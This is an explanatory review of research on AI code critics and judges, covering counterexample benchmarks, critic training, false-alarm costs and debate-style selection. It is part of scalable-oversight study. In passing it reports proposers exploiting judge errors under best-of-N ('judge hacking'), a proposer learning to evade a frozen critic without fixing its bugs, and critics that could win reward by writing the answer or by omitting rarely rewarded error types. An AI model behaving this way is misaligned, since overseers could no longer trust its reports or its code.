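A critic that supplies a counterexample saves the judge a search, but somebody still has to confirm that the input is a fair test. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, automated this for REFUTE, a set of 324 incorrect programs that people had submitted to the competition site Codeforces. The model reads the problem and the program, then writes a script that prints an input. Two checks follow:

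1. A validator, a short program specific to the problem, confirms that the input obeys the problem's rules.
2. The computer runs the incorrect program and a known correct solution on that input. If their outputs differ, the input is a counterexample.

Suppose the prime-counting program wrongly includes 1, and the problem allows N from 1 to 1,048,576. The validator rejects N = −5, on which any program might fail. It accepts N = 10, where the faulty program returns 5 and the correct solution returns 4.

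Comparing outputs works only when each input has a single right answer. Sinha and colleagues therefore dropped the 152 of their initial 647 problems that accepted several answers or required the program to interact with the grader. Problems with several right answers need a checker, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable.

Validators and checkers can have bugs too. For *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), experienced competitive programmers wrote validators for 39 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. The researchers tested every validator and custom checker on a working judging site. They also reran every program on the official tests and kept only those that got the same score as before.

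Ordinary software rarely comes with a validator. Yao and colleagues used a second agent to reject tests that went beyond the task description. This requires judging what the user wanted, which can introduce errors that checking whether an input N is within range does not.

### How often models find one

The best model on REFUTE, o3-mini, found a counterexample for about 9% of the programs. Sinha and colleagues estimated from its competition rating that it could solve about 49% of the problems those programs were written for. They conclude that finding the flaw in a subtly wrong program can be harder for a model than writing a correct one. *CodeHacker* (2026), which presents an AI agent for breaking contest programs, similarly argues that finding a counterexample often takes as deep an understanding of the algorithm and its edge cases as writing a solution does.

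But the comparison between 9% and 49% exaggerates the difference, because the researchers picked programs that were hard to break. They preferred ones that had passed all the official tests until another contestant found a failing input. They removed 58 programs that a random test generator could break without looking at the code, and 21 whose authors had deliberately made them fail on one unlikely number, perhaps to bait other contestants into trying to break them. A critic would probably do better on bugs in everyday code.

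These models also date from early 2025. In 2026, the agent that Yao and colleagues used exposed a fault in 34.4% of programs that had passed their benchmarks' tests. Some of the other programs were presumably correct, so the agent's success rate on faulty programs was presumably higher. The two sets of programs are too different for the percentages to measure progress, but a critic can clearly do better than 9%.

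The way the models failed on REFUTE is more informative than the score. In one condition, Sinha and colleagues told each model to write a slow, simple solution, generate random inputs, and stop when the simple solution and the submitted program disagreed. On average, 35% of attempts ended in a false counterexample, and 86% of those came from a mistake in the model's own simple solution. When DeepSeek-V3 could compare against the official solution instead, its success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%, which means much of its difficulty had been in knowing the right output.

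A critic reviewing new software has no official solution. If it gets the expected output wrong, it will send the judge a false alarm with a specific input and a real difference between two programs, which may be more convincing than a vague complaint. But o3-mini's success rate rose only from 8.6% to 9.3% when it simply read the official solution alongside the faulty program.

### Inputs a judge can work out

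An input can expose a fault and still be useless to a judge who can't work out the right answer. Zhong and colleagues, whose non-programmers chose among database queries by looking at tiny databases, wanted inputs that were both simple and informative. They measured informativeness in bits, using entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty:

expected information gain = entropy before the answer − average entropy after it

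If two candidate queries have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits. A database on which both queries return the same result has an information gain of zero, because the person's answer can't distinguish them. If the results differ and people pick the right result 90% of the time, the expected gain is about 0.51 bits.

To find a good database, the system generates many large random ones and keeps the most informative. It then deletes 5% of the records at a time, trying a different deletion when one loses information. Finally, it picks the most informative version with no more than 30 records.

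Zhong and colleagues tested this search on a simulated judge who always answered correctly. Codex's first choice of query was right 72% of the time. Asking one question about the sample databases that came with the data set raised this to 86%, but those databases held an average of 33,295 records, far too many for a person to read. Asking up to three questions about the system's own databases raised it to 91%, with an average of ten records in all. A single question about one of these small databases raised it to 81%, so it was less informative than a question about a large database, but a person could read the records.

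Real people chose the right output 72% of the time. Databases with few records were not always simple to work with. Some people complained that small databases required awkward arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. Others lost time on vague requests, such as counting Kyle's friends when there were two students called Kyle. That input exposes a gap in the specification, so even a careful judge cannot determine the right answer.

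Well-chosen inputs also exposed mistakes by the experts. Two of the researchers used the system themselves and corrected 61 of the 240 expert-written queries. For example, the expert's query for "Who is the youngest person?" returned only one name even if several people tied. Using the system under test to write the answer key could have biased the results in its favour, but one of the original data set's creators endorsed the corrections.

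### Searching the repository and running the code

Most of these experiments used short, self-contained programs. In ordinary code review, a developer proposes a change to a large collection of files, called a repository, and the fault may depend on a file that the change doesn't touch. Suppose a change passes a user's path to the /safedir function. A symbolic link is dangerous unless code elsewhere resolves links first. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines has to guess whether that happens, so it may miss a real security hole or report one that isn't there.

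*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-5's code reviews at OpenAI with and without tools. When GPT-5 could read only the change, it identified many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also search the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers added both tools together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

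REFUTE gives some evidence on the effect of running code alone, since its programs have no surrounding repository. Sinha and colleagues let models run code up to ten times before proposing an input. The success rate of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 5.8% to 8.6%, but o3-mini's fell from 8.6% to 6.8%. The benefit to input validity was clearer. DeepSeek-R1 submitted 45 inputs that failed the validity checks without tools and none with them, partly because a rule let it try again after a rejection.

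Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computing a later reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, could use for thinking. Even with a small fraction of what the proposer had used, it found a large share of the serious problems that people had already confirmed. More thinking mainly reduced false alarms. Reducing the computing hurt performance more on AI-written code than on human-written code, which is a concern if critics will mostly review AI-written code. The test counted only known problems, so it excluded any new ones that a longer review might have found.

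### Staying silent when nothing is wrong

A critic that objects to everything catches every faulty program. Recchia and colleagues' results on Python650 show how much models differ in this respect.

| Reviewer | Faulty programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 97.8% | 0.9% | 98.4% |
| o3-mini | 97.8% | 3.5% | 97.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.2% | 19.4% | 86.9% |
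| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.9% | 39.6% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 17.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.4% | 29.1% | 67.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o have similar accuracy but would make very different critics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed few bugs but objected to two in five correct programs, while GPT-4o missed two in five bugs.

False alarms become a bigger problem as proposers improve. Half the programs in Python650 are faulty, but the strongest proposer that Elasky and colleagues tested wrote only about 26 faulty programs in every 100. At the rates in the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would object to about 23 of those 26 faulty programs and 29 of the 74 correct ones, so more than half its objections would be false alarms. About 9% of o3-mini's objections would be false alarms.

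Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a critic should report a suspected bug. If p is the probability that the report is correct, its expected value is

p × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a report takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5. The report is worth making if the probability that the bug is real is above 23%. If false alarms lead developers to ignore the critic, so that each one wastes 60 minutes instead of 5, the probability has to be above 58%. OpenAI let its reviewer for developers miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues think that oversensitivity is acceptable for automated checks during training.

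Benchmarks made up entirely of faulty programs can't measure whether a critic stays silent when code is correct. Two examples are REFUTE and the code-breaking part of UOJ-Bench, which *Beyond the Verdict* uses. The UOJ-Bench part has 479 programs that failed the standard tests and 1,046 that passed them but failed on an input that a user of the site later found. *Beyond the Verdict* notes this limitation and also uses 900 programs by five AI models and five human competitors, with labels from the official tests.

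A judge could require a counterexample before considering any objection. This would filter out complaints about inputs that the program handles correctly, provided the judge can recognise the correct output. But the judge would also dismiss a real bug if the critic had found it but couldn't construct an input to trigger it.

### Judges differ by task

The help a judge needs from a critic depends on what the judge does badly alone. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models as judges on 5,352 pairs, without letting them run any code. Each pair had one right item and one wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Some pairs were programs for the same problem. Others were repairs to a faulty program, which came with its error message, or test cases, each with an input and an expected output.

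| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.9% | 75.1% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |

Most judges did worst on test cases. Qwen3-8B was fairly good at choosing between programs but close to guessing on test cases. This suggests that counterexamples may be hard to check, because a judge that can't tell whether an expected output is right has to trust the critic. However, the inputs came from existing contest tests, and a critic could choose inputs whose outputs are easier to work out.

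Swapping the order of the two items also changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. When models scored each program separately from 1 to 5, about half the pairs ended in a tie. The five-point scale probably produced more ties than a choice between "correct" and "incorrect" would have. Someone reviewing a single program has no second one to compare it with, so accuracy on pairs may overstate how well a judge would do in practice.

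Judges' accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, was right about 88% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 61% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's pairs were harder for judges in general, but even after Jiang and colleagues adjusted for this, the judges' relative performance changed with the model that wrote the code. They suspect that coding style and formatting influence the verdicts. A team choosing a critic or judge should therefore test it on code from the proposer whose work it will review.

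### Which abilities researchers have varied in front of a judge

To show that an ability helps a judge, an experiment must vary that ability and keep the judge and the programs the same. The best evidence of this kind concerns inputs that expose a fault. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, programmers chose correctly about twice as often when they first judged inputs with proposed outputs, though part of the improvement came from the system removing programs that conflicted with their answers. Zhong and colleagues compared ways of choosing inputs, but only with the simulated judge.

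Tufano and colleagues varied how many real faults a review pointed out, and developers reported more of these faults only when the review pointed out all of them. This is experimental evidence that locating faults helps people list them, but the developers did not have to accept or reject the programs.

The evidence about the accuracy of a critic's verdicts is only correlational, because Elasky and colleagues' pairings differed in their critics, judges and programs all at once. OpenAI's comparison of tools did change what the reviewer could do, but people only rated its comments, and nobody measured whether they led to better decisions about the code.

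No known experiment has varied only the number of false alarms shown to someone judging whole programs. Kaufman and Murali found that inaccurate explanations made programmers worse at judging assertions, which suggests that false alarms would do harm. An experiment could measure how much harm by giving judges the same true report with none, one or several false ones added, and by including correct programs, for which every objection is false.

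## How are code critics trained?

Developers usually train a critic by having it write several critiques of a program, scoring each one, and adjusting the model to write critiques more like those that scored well. Scoring is the hard part because a critique, unlike a program, can't be run against a test suite. Researchers have tried four measures, and the table shows what each would reward in a critique of the /safedir function.

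| What the reward measures | The critique scores well if |
|---|---|
| Human ratings | a person who knows about the hole sees that the critique describes it |
| Agreement with test results | the critique calls the function incorrect, and the function fails its tests |
| The proposer's next attempt | the proposer reads the critique and writes a version that passes |
| A confirmed failure | the critique names /safedir-private/salaries.txt, and a checker confirms that the function opens that file |

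These rewards can favour different critics. A critic could earn the second reward by falsely claiming that /safedir/../etc/passwd gets through, because that reward depends only on the verdict. It could earn the third by writing a corrected function without saying what was wrong with the original.

### Ratings from people who know the bug

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on human ratings because they wanted a method that would also work on tasks with no test suite. They followed the usual steps of RLHF, with one addition at the start:

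1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the edited program, three written by models and one made from their own description of the bug. They rated the overall quality of each critique and whether it mentioned the bug.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings.
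4. They trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Each planted bug was supposed to be one that an existing critic sometimes missed. This rule was not strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The researchers updated the existing critic twice over several months, so ChatGPT had missed some bugs and an early version of CriticGPT had missed others.

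Knowing about a bug makes critiques easier to rate, because the rater can at least see which one found it. Critics trained only on ratings of unmodified code did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed too often about those critiques for the reward model to learn much. GPT-4 stood in for the human raters in this comparison, and the researchers had limited computing power, so a much larger set of ratings might still work.

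Contractors can still make mistakes when rating critiques of code with a known bug. A critique usually makes several claims, and a contractor who can check one of them may still give credit for another that is convincing but false.

Training greatly improved critics' ability to catch planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues compared critics of several sizes. They estimated that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times more computing in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to miss as few planted bugs as the trained critic. They call this extrapolation naive. The estimate also favors the trained critic, because the test bugs came from the same process as most of its training data.

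Natural bugs are a harder test, and the critic found more of them and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. But it had also learned to leave out many types of error that contractors had rarely planted, because mentioning them would seldom have raised its reward.

### Searching for a fuller critique

CriticGPT does not simply give the first critique it writes. Each of its comments begins by quoting a passage of the program, and a search procedure uses this format to make it keep looking for problems:

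1. The system makes the critic start with a quotation and samples four critiques.
2. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes the critic add another quotation and comment to each in four different ways, which gives eight longer critiques.
3. It repeats the second step twice, for a total of 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
4. It picks the critique with the highest total, where

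total = reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique quotes three passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.3 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.4, the longer one does, 2.4 to 2.2. The researchers tried four bonuses, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages, and used the third setting for most of their results.

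A larger bonus makes the critic find more faults but also raise more false alarms. Without the search, the trained critic made few false claims, but on natural bugs it could cover fewer of the serious problems than ordinary ChatGPT did. The search made up for this. When the researchers applied the same search to ordinary ChatGPT, its coverage improved too, but its false alarms never fell as low as the trained critic's. So training mainly made the claims more reliable, and the search increased their number.

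### Agreement with test results

A test suite lets researchers score a critic's verdict without paying anyone to read the critique. They need the tests only during training, so the finished critic can review programs that have none. *CodeRL* (2022), an early version of this idea, used a small model as the critic to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass. These predictions helped to train the model that wrote the programs, but the critic gave no reasons for them.

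*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on about 23,000 programming problems. On a fifth of these, the model writes a critique of another model's solution, ending in a verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. On the rest, the model writes its own solution, and the reward is the share of tests the solution passes.

The researchers mainly wanted to produce a model that was better at programming. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on both writing and judging code raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, from 54.2% to 59.0%. Training on writing alone raised it to 56.6%. The researchers also used LiveCodeBench to choose which version of the model to keep, so these scores are probably a little high. Across all their coding benchmarks, training on both tasks beat training on writing alone by an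 average of 1.5 points. Training on judging alone made the model slightly worse at programming.

Ruan and colleagues labeled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, because some correct programs ran out of time on slow tests. If the /safedir function passed nine of its ten tests, it would be labeled correct, and a critic that found its flaw would get no reward.

Using the critiques to choose between finished programs brought no improvement. The researchers had the trained model write ten solutions to each problem and 64 critiques of each solution, then picked the solution with the most favourable verdicts. They conclude that a model can't reliably judge its own final answer without the reasoning that led to it. That is too strong as a general rule, since the Qwen3.5-122B critic that Elasky and colleagues tested reached a macro-F1 of 0.86 on programs written by the same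 model. But the result shows that rewarding a model for correct verdicts may not make its verdicts useful.

*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains the critic and the proposer together, so the critic practises on the mistakes the proposer is currently making. The proposer writes eight programs for each problem, and automated tests check each one. The critic learns to predict whether each program passed, to score passing programs clearly above failing ones, and to name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong library call.

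The critic's scores also help to train the proposer. Tests that only report pass or fail treat two failing programs alike, even if one is nearly right. Cao and He therefore add the critic's opinion, and give it more weight on problems where the critic agrees with the tests:

training signal = A + 0.5 × ρ × S

A is the number of standard deviations a program's test result is above or below its group's average, and S is the same measure for the critic's score. The correlation between the scores and the test results, ρ, is high when they agree and zero when they are unrelated.

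Suppose a group has four programs. Two pass the tests, and the critic scores them 0.9 and 0.7. The other two fail, and the critic scores them 0.3 and 0.1. The tests alone would give signals of +1, +1, −1 and −1. With the critic, the signals are about +1.57, +1.28, −1.28 and −1.57, so the proposer learns more from the programs that the critic rated highest and lowest. When every program in the group fails, however, the correlation can't be calculated, so the critic can't help with the problems where the proposer learns least from test results.

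With this method, Qwen3-8B solved an average of 48.3% of the problems on six benchmarks, compared with 44.9% when it learned from tests alone. When the critic always had full weight, the average was 46.0%. Given one passing and one failing program, the trained critic scored the passing one higher 72.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for a critic that had only a prompt. These two figures need some caution because the paper reports the same two for a different task, choosing which generated tests to trust. Training also raised the critic's F1 score for naming the type of failure from 38 to 65. Knowing the type of failure is more useful to a judge than a bare verdict, but much less informative than a counterexample.

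### Judging an agent's whole run

A coding agent may take hundreds of steps to repair a program as it reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read the record of such a run and decide whether the repair had succeeded. The runs came from a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed runs on the same task and explained why their outcomes differed. In the first stage of training, the critic learned to imitate these explanations on about 10,000 runs. In the second, it judged about 109,000 more runs and received a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the unit tests and −1 when it didn't. The table compares its results on 43,445 runs from tasks not used in training with those of a baseline that accepts every run.

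| | Accepts everything | Untrained model | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs accepted | 100% | 85% | 67% | 85% |
| Failed runs rejected | 0% | 0.3% | 62% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 66% | 57% | 66% | 78% |

The untrained model almost never rejected a run, and nearly a tenth of its answers were in a format the software could not read. It learned to reject runs through imitation training, but it rejected so many good ones that it was no more accurate than accepting every run would have been. Training with rewards fixed most of that. Of the runs the final model accepted, 18% had failed, compared with 34% of all runs.

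The model still accepted about a third of the failed runs, and its accuracy varied by task source. On tasks from R2E-Gym, one of the three sources, it was 62% accurate, while accepting every run would have scored 68%. The model also explains each verdict, but Hu and Chong have not yet evaluated the explanations. The reward doesn't depend on them, so the model could be reaching correct verdicts for the wrong reasons.

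### The proposer's next attempt

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a critic called CTRL. The critic analyses a program, suggests changes and gives a verdict. A proposer, which stays fixed during training, then revises the program, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests.

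The researchers used 18,820 contest problems from a data set called TACO. Few critiques from an untrained model lead to a successful revision, so the researchers started with supervised training. The model wrote critiques while it could see the test results, then learned to produce the same critiques without them. In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning, comparing several critiques of the same program. The critic learned nothing from a program if every critique led to a pass or every critique led to a failure.

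The next table gives the results of one revision on CodeContests, as percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Wrong programs put right | Correct programs broken | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.9% |
| Untrained | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.4% |
| After the supervised stage | 3.5% | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 0.9% | 11.8% |

Nearly two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from revisions breaking fewer correct programs. The reward evidently teaches a critic some restraint in criticizing correct code, and judges also need critics to have this restraint. After five rounds of critique and revision, the proposer solved 16.2% of the problems.

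The critic could also help a stronger proposer that it had not trained with. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with advice from the untrained critic (35.4%) than from the trained one (33.4%).

A newer critic gained less from similar training. In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward critiques for improving a program's test score, with extra marks for resembling a reference critique and for quality as rated by GPT-5.2. They started with a model for writing Lean proofs because it had already learned to split a goal into smaller ones. With the trained critic's help, a proposer solved 69 of 175 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 64 with the same critic before training and 36 with no critic. The five-problem gain from training could easily be chance. Most of the benefit came from having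 a critic at all, and some of that may have come just from getting another attempt.

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, also train critics to improve the proposer's work, but they don't use the proposer's results as a reward. Every five or ten steps, their critics read a coding agent's record and advise the agent on strategy. For example, a critic might point out that the agent keeps repeating a command that fails. The researchers trained small critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate advice from Claude Opus 4.6 on 500 repair tasks. They then trained the smaller critic further. An AI judge picked the best and worst of ten pieces of advice, based on correctness and clarity, and the critic learned to prefer the best to the worst.

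Six larger agents each solved between 5.6 and 16.0 percentage points more of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the best of these critics than without one. For some agents, training the critic was essential. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 20.4% of the tasks alone, 16.8% with the untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, and 34.8% with the same critic after training.

Gandhi and colleagues told their critics not to suggest specific code. When they let Claude Opus 4.6 give detailed advice as the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the tasks, compared with 26.8% when Claude could discuss only strategy. Claude was doing much of the programming when it gave detailed advice. In a sample of 50 tasks, Qwen copied more than 30% of its final code from that advice in 23 cases, compared with one case when the advice was about strategy. Rewarding a critic for the proposer's success would encourage this, because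 the critic could get the reward by supplying the answer.

### A failure that a checker confirms

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a critic for finding a counterexample. The critic reads a proposer's program and suggests one test that it predicts the program will fail. An outside validator checks the test. If the program fails, the critic gets 1 and the proposer gets 0. If the program passes or the test is invalid, the proposer gets 1 and the critic gets 0.

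The method follows from what it means for a program to be correct. Let R(c) be 1 if the program passes test c and 0 if it fails. The program is correct when

min R(c) = 1, taken over all valid tests c.

Nobody can run every valid test to find the minimum, so the critic looks for a test on which R(c) is 0. As the critic learns to find such tests, the proposer learns to write programs that pass them.

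Wu and colleagues used a critic to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 2,000 problems, and its average score across a set of coding benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2. A rival method that used ready-made tests and about 22,000 training problems reached 52.3. The rival method ran 7.86 million tests during training, compared with 192,000 for the method with a critic.

The researchers also tried freezing the critic while the proposer kept learning. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. They report that the frozen critic's tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and that the proposer learned to avoid detection without really fixing its bugs. The falling share doesn't prove this, because an improving proposer also leaves fewer bugs to find. The proposer scored 92.1%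 on HumanEval with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the other, a difference of only two problems out of 164.

The same team found clearer evidence of evasion in an experiment on writing biographies rather than code, in which the critic picked out a statement it thought was false. Training against a frozen critic led the proposer to make fewer false statements, but also reduced its true ones from 19.6 per biography to 17.8. When the critic kept learning, the proposer cut its errors nearly as much and made 21.6 true statements per biography. Training also depended on the validator. When the researchers replaced its decisions with random ones, the proposer ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

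For code, a validator needs a way to determine the correct output, which is the oracle problem. The critic also has to propose a test for every program and cannot label a program correct. This does little harm in training, where the validator discards the false alarms, but a human reviewer would get a false alarm with every correct program.

### Does a critic that improves programs also inform a judge?

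A proposer and a judge need different things from a critique. "Use os.path.commonpath instead" may be enough for a proposer to fix the bug that exposes /safedir-private, but a judge can't tell from it whether the old function exposed any file, or which one.

CTRL provides the best evidence on whether learning to help the proposer also makes a critic better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, because Xie and colleagues measured both. In their experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved after one revision from 8.4% to 11.8%, but it barely improved the critic's verdicts, whose macro-F1 rose from 0.686 to 0.691. The verdicts had already improved from 0.612 in the supervised stage, when the critic learned from critiques based on the actual test results.

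Part of the explanation may be that a critique can help just by prompting a new attempt. When the first attempt usually fails, another may succeed even if the critic misdiagnosed the bug. The trained critic did lead to larger rewrites. The average similarity score between the old and new code was 0.31, compared with 0.48 when the model critiqued itself without training. Some of those rewrites may have fixed real faults that the critic identified, but a critique that only prompts another attempt gives a judge no information.

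On JudgeBench, which covers general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics as well as code, CTRL picked the better of two answers 64.3% of the time, similar to much stronger models of the period. This figure, like those for ExecuCritic and SWE-Critix, measures the critic's own verdicts, not whether someone else would judge a program more accurately after reading the critique. CriticGPT's reports helped human reviewers list more faults, but its training rewarded critiques that people rated highly, not improvements to the program.

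Rewarding critics for confirmed failures seems the most promising way to help a judge, because they learn to produce tests that the judge can run. The judge must still work out which tests to trust. Only about four in ten of the tests from Wu and colleagues' critic exposed a real error, so a judge without the validator would have to recognise the rest as false alarms.

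## Does optimising the critic make verdicts more accurate?

An ordinary model with a suitable prompt can serve as a critic without being optimised. Optimising the critic means training it to persuade the judge, or generating many critiques and keeping the one that most lowers the judge's rating of the program. In the most direct test on code, adding a critic helped, but optimising it made no measurable difference. In a larger experiment on mathematics, training a critic alongside the proposer kept the judge reliable for longer, but only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

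Both experiments mainly measured how often the proposer's answers were correct rather than how often the judge's verdicts were. Suppose a harsh critic lowers the judge's score for every program by the same amount. The judge will reject more correct programs, but correct programs will still score higher than faulty ones, so a proposer that learns from the scores will still learn to write correct programs.

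### When the judge chooses alone

Best-of-N draws N programs and keeps the one the judge rates highest. It can substitute for training because both push the proposer's output towards whatever the judge approves, and it takes less compute. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested it without a critic on 120 LiveCodeBench problems. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them itself without running them. With one program per problem, the share it accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the hidden tests. With the highest-rated of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

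If a is the share of programs that are correct, the gap is

gap = (1 − a) × false acceptance rate − a × false rejection rate.

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the share of programs that are correct, and it reaches that limit when the judge accepts everything. With 29% of programs correct, the limit is 71 points, so a gap of 59 is close to the worst possible. A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, still had a gap of 38 points on the same pool of programs. A panel of judges wouldn't solve the problem either. In a related test, three judges all accepted the same 16% of faulty programs, about 2.4 times as many as if their mistakes had been independent.

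### A tree of programs and critiques

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to test both adding a critic and optimising it. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 programs, 50 critiques of each program and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500 per problem. The critic was told not to concede, so it attacked correct programs too.

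A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each branch of the tree and answered yes or no to whether the program would pass all the hidden tests. Its score for the program was

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P is the probability the model gave to each word.

The table shows how selection works, using invented scores for the /safedir function and a repaired version that checks for the closing slash. The judge sees each program alone, then with each of three critiques.

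| | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average with critique | Lowest with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty version | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Repaired version | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Without a critic, the judge would choose the faulty version. An unoptimised critic is equally likely to give any of its critiques, so each program's score is its average across them, and the repaired version wins. A fully optimised critic always gives the most damaging critique, so the proposer picks the program that scores highest after its worst critique, which is called min-max selection. This widens the repaired version's margin but does not change the choice.

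Optimising the critic can also make verdicts less accurate. Suppose the third critique of the repaired version makes a false claim that fools the judge, so the score is 0.1 instead of 0.6. The repaired version still wins on average score, by 0.53 to 0.5, but it now loses on lowest score, by 0.1 to 0.2.

Arcadia Alignment also calculated what happens between these extremes. Suppose the critic draws m critiques at random from its 50 (possibly the same one twice) and keeps the most damaging. If r is a critique's rank, with 50 the most damaging, the probability of choosing it is

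(r ÷ 50)^m − ((r − 1) ÷ 50)^m.

For the most damaging critique, this is 2% when m is 1 and 18% when m is 10. The same formula applies to the proposer's choice among its 50 programs, so the researchers could vary the optimisation pressure on each side separately without generating new text.

### The critic helped, but optimising it did not

The main experiment used only 28 problems, each of which Sonnet solved in more than 5% but at most 60% of its attempts. Ten came from LiveCodeBench. The others were ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean.

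On the LiveCodeBench problems, when programs were selected by the judge's score alone, increasing the proposer's draws from 1 to 20 raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of selected programs that were correct. This is judge hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. With an unoptimised critic, increasing the number of draws improved the selected programs, and adding an unoptimised rebuttal improved them further. Letting the critic or the rebutter pick the best of ten attempts brought no measurable further improvement.

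The extra text does not explain the improvement. When the researchers let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate, its programs got better, but selecting among them by the judge's score still lowered their quality, and debate still did better. On the puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. On the Lean proofs, a critic helped, but rebuttals lowered accuracy, and extra thinking helped more than debate. Optimising the critic made little difference on any of the three tasks. The broad pattern was the same with other debaters and judges, and on another 30 problems chosen more randomly.

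A follow-up analysis helps to explain why the unoptimised critic did so well. Its score for each program was an average over many critiques, so a single unusually good or bad critique mattered less. Averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while using the same critiques to find the most damaging one had almost none, except perhaps on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A team that can generate ten critiques of each program should therefore probably average the judge's ten scores. If it can generate only one, it should expect a smaller benefit than the study found.

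### Two bugs, one found and one missed

The effect of optimising the critic varied across the ten LiveCodeBench problems in the average. Verdicts became more accurate on five of them, where the strongest critiques were better at working out a numerical counterexample, and less accurate on one, where even the strongest critique didn't contain a working counterexample.

One of the five problems concerns a tree with N arms, each M vertices long. A walker starts at the centre and moves at random, and the program must compute the average number of steps until the walker has visited every vertex. The faulty program used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which the proposer had guessed from one worked example. A weak critique tested N = 2 and M = 1, but a calculation error led it to accept the program's answer of 6, and the judge gave the program a score of 0.59. A stronger critique tested the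 same input and gave the right answer as 4, and the judge's score dropped to 0.

The right answer is 5. The walker takes one step to the first end, one step back, and then an average of three more to reach the other end. So the program does fail on this input, but the critique gave the right answer as 4 and the judge believed it. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, and it led to the right choice of program. But a judge that accepts 4 here might also accept it as an objection to a correct program that prints 5.

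The problem where optimisation hurt was to find the greatest production a factory can reach on a budget. Part of the program finds the cheapest mix of two machines for a given number of items. It repeatedly discards a third of the possibilities, which works only if the cost falls steadily and then rises. Because the factory can't buy part of a machine, the cost can go up and down several times. The critic correctly found this flaw but couldn't prove that it mattered. It worked through two examples, miscalculated some of the costs, and admitted that the program got both right.

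In the first example, one machine handled 2 items for a price of 3, the other handled 3 for a price of 4, and the factory needed to process 6. Raising the required number of items from 6 to 9 would have exposed the bug, because the program then finds a cost of 13, although three of the second machine would do the job for 12. Sampling more critiques can find such an input only if the critic sometimes writes a critique that contains it.

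### How much can the null result bear?

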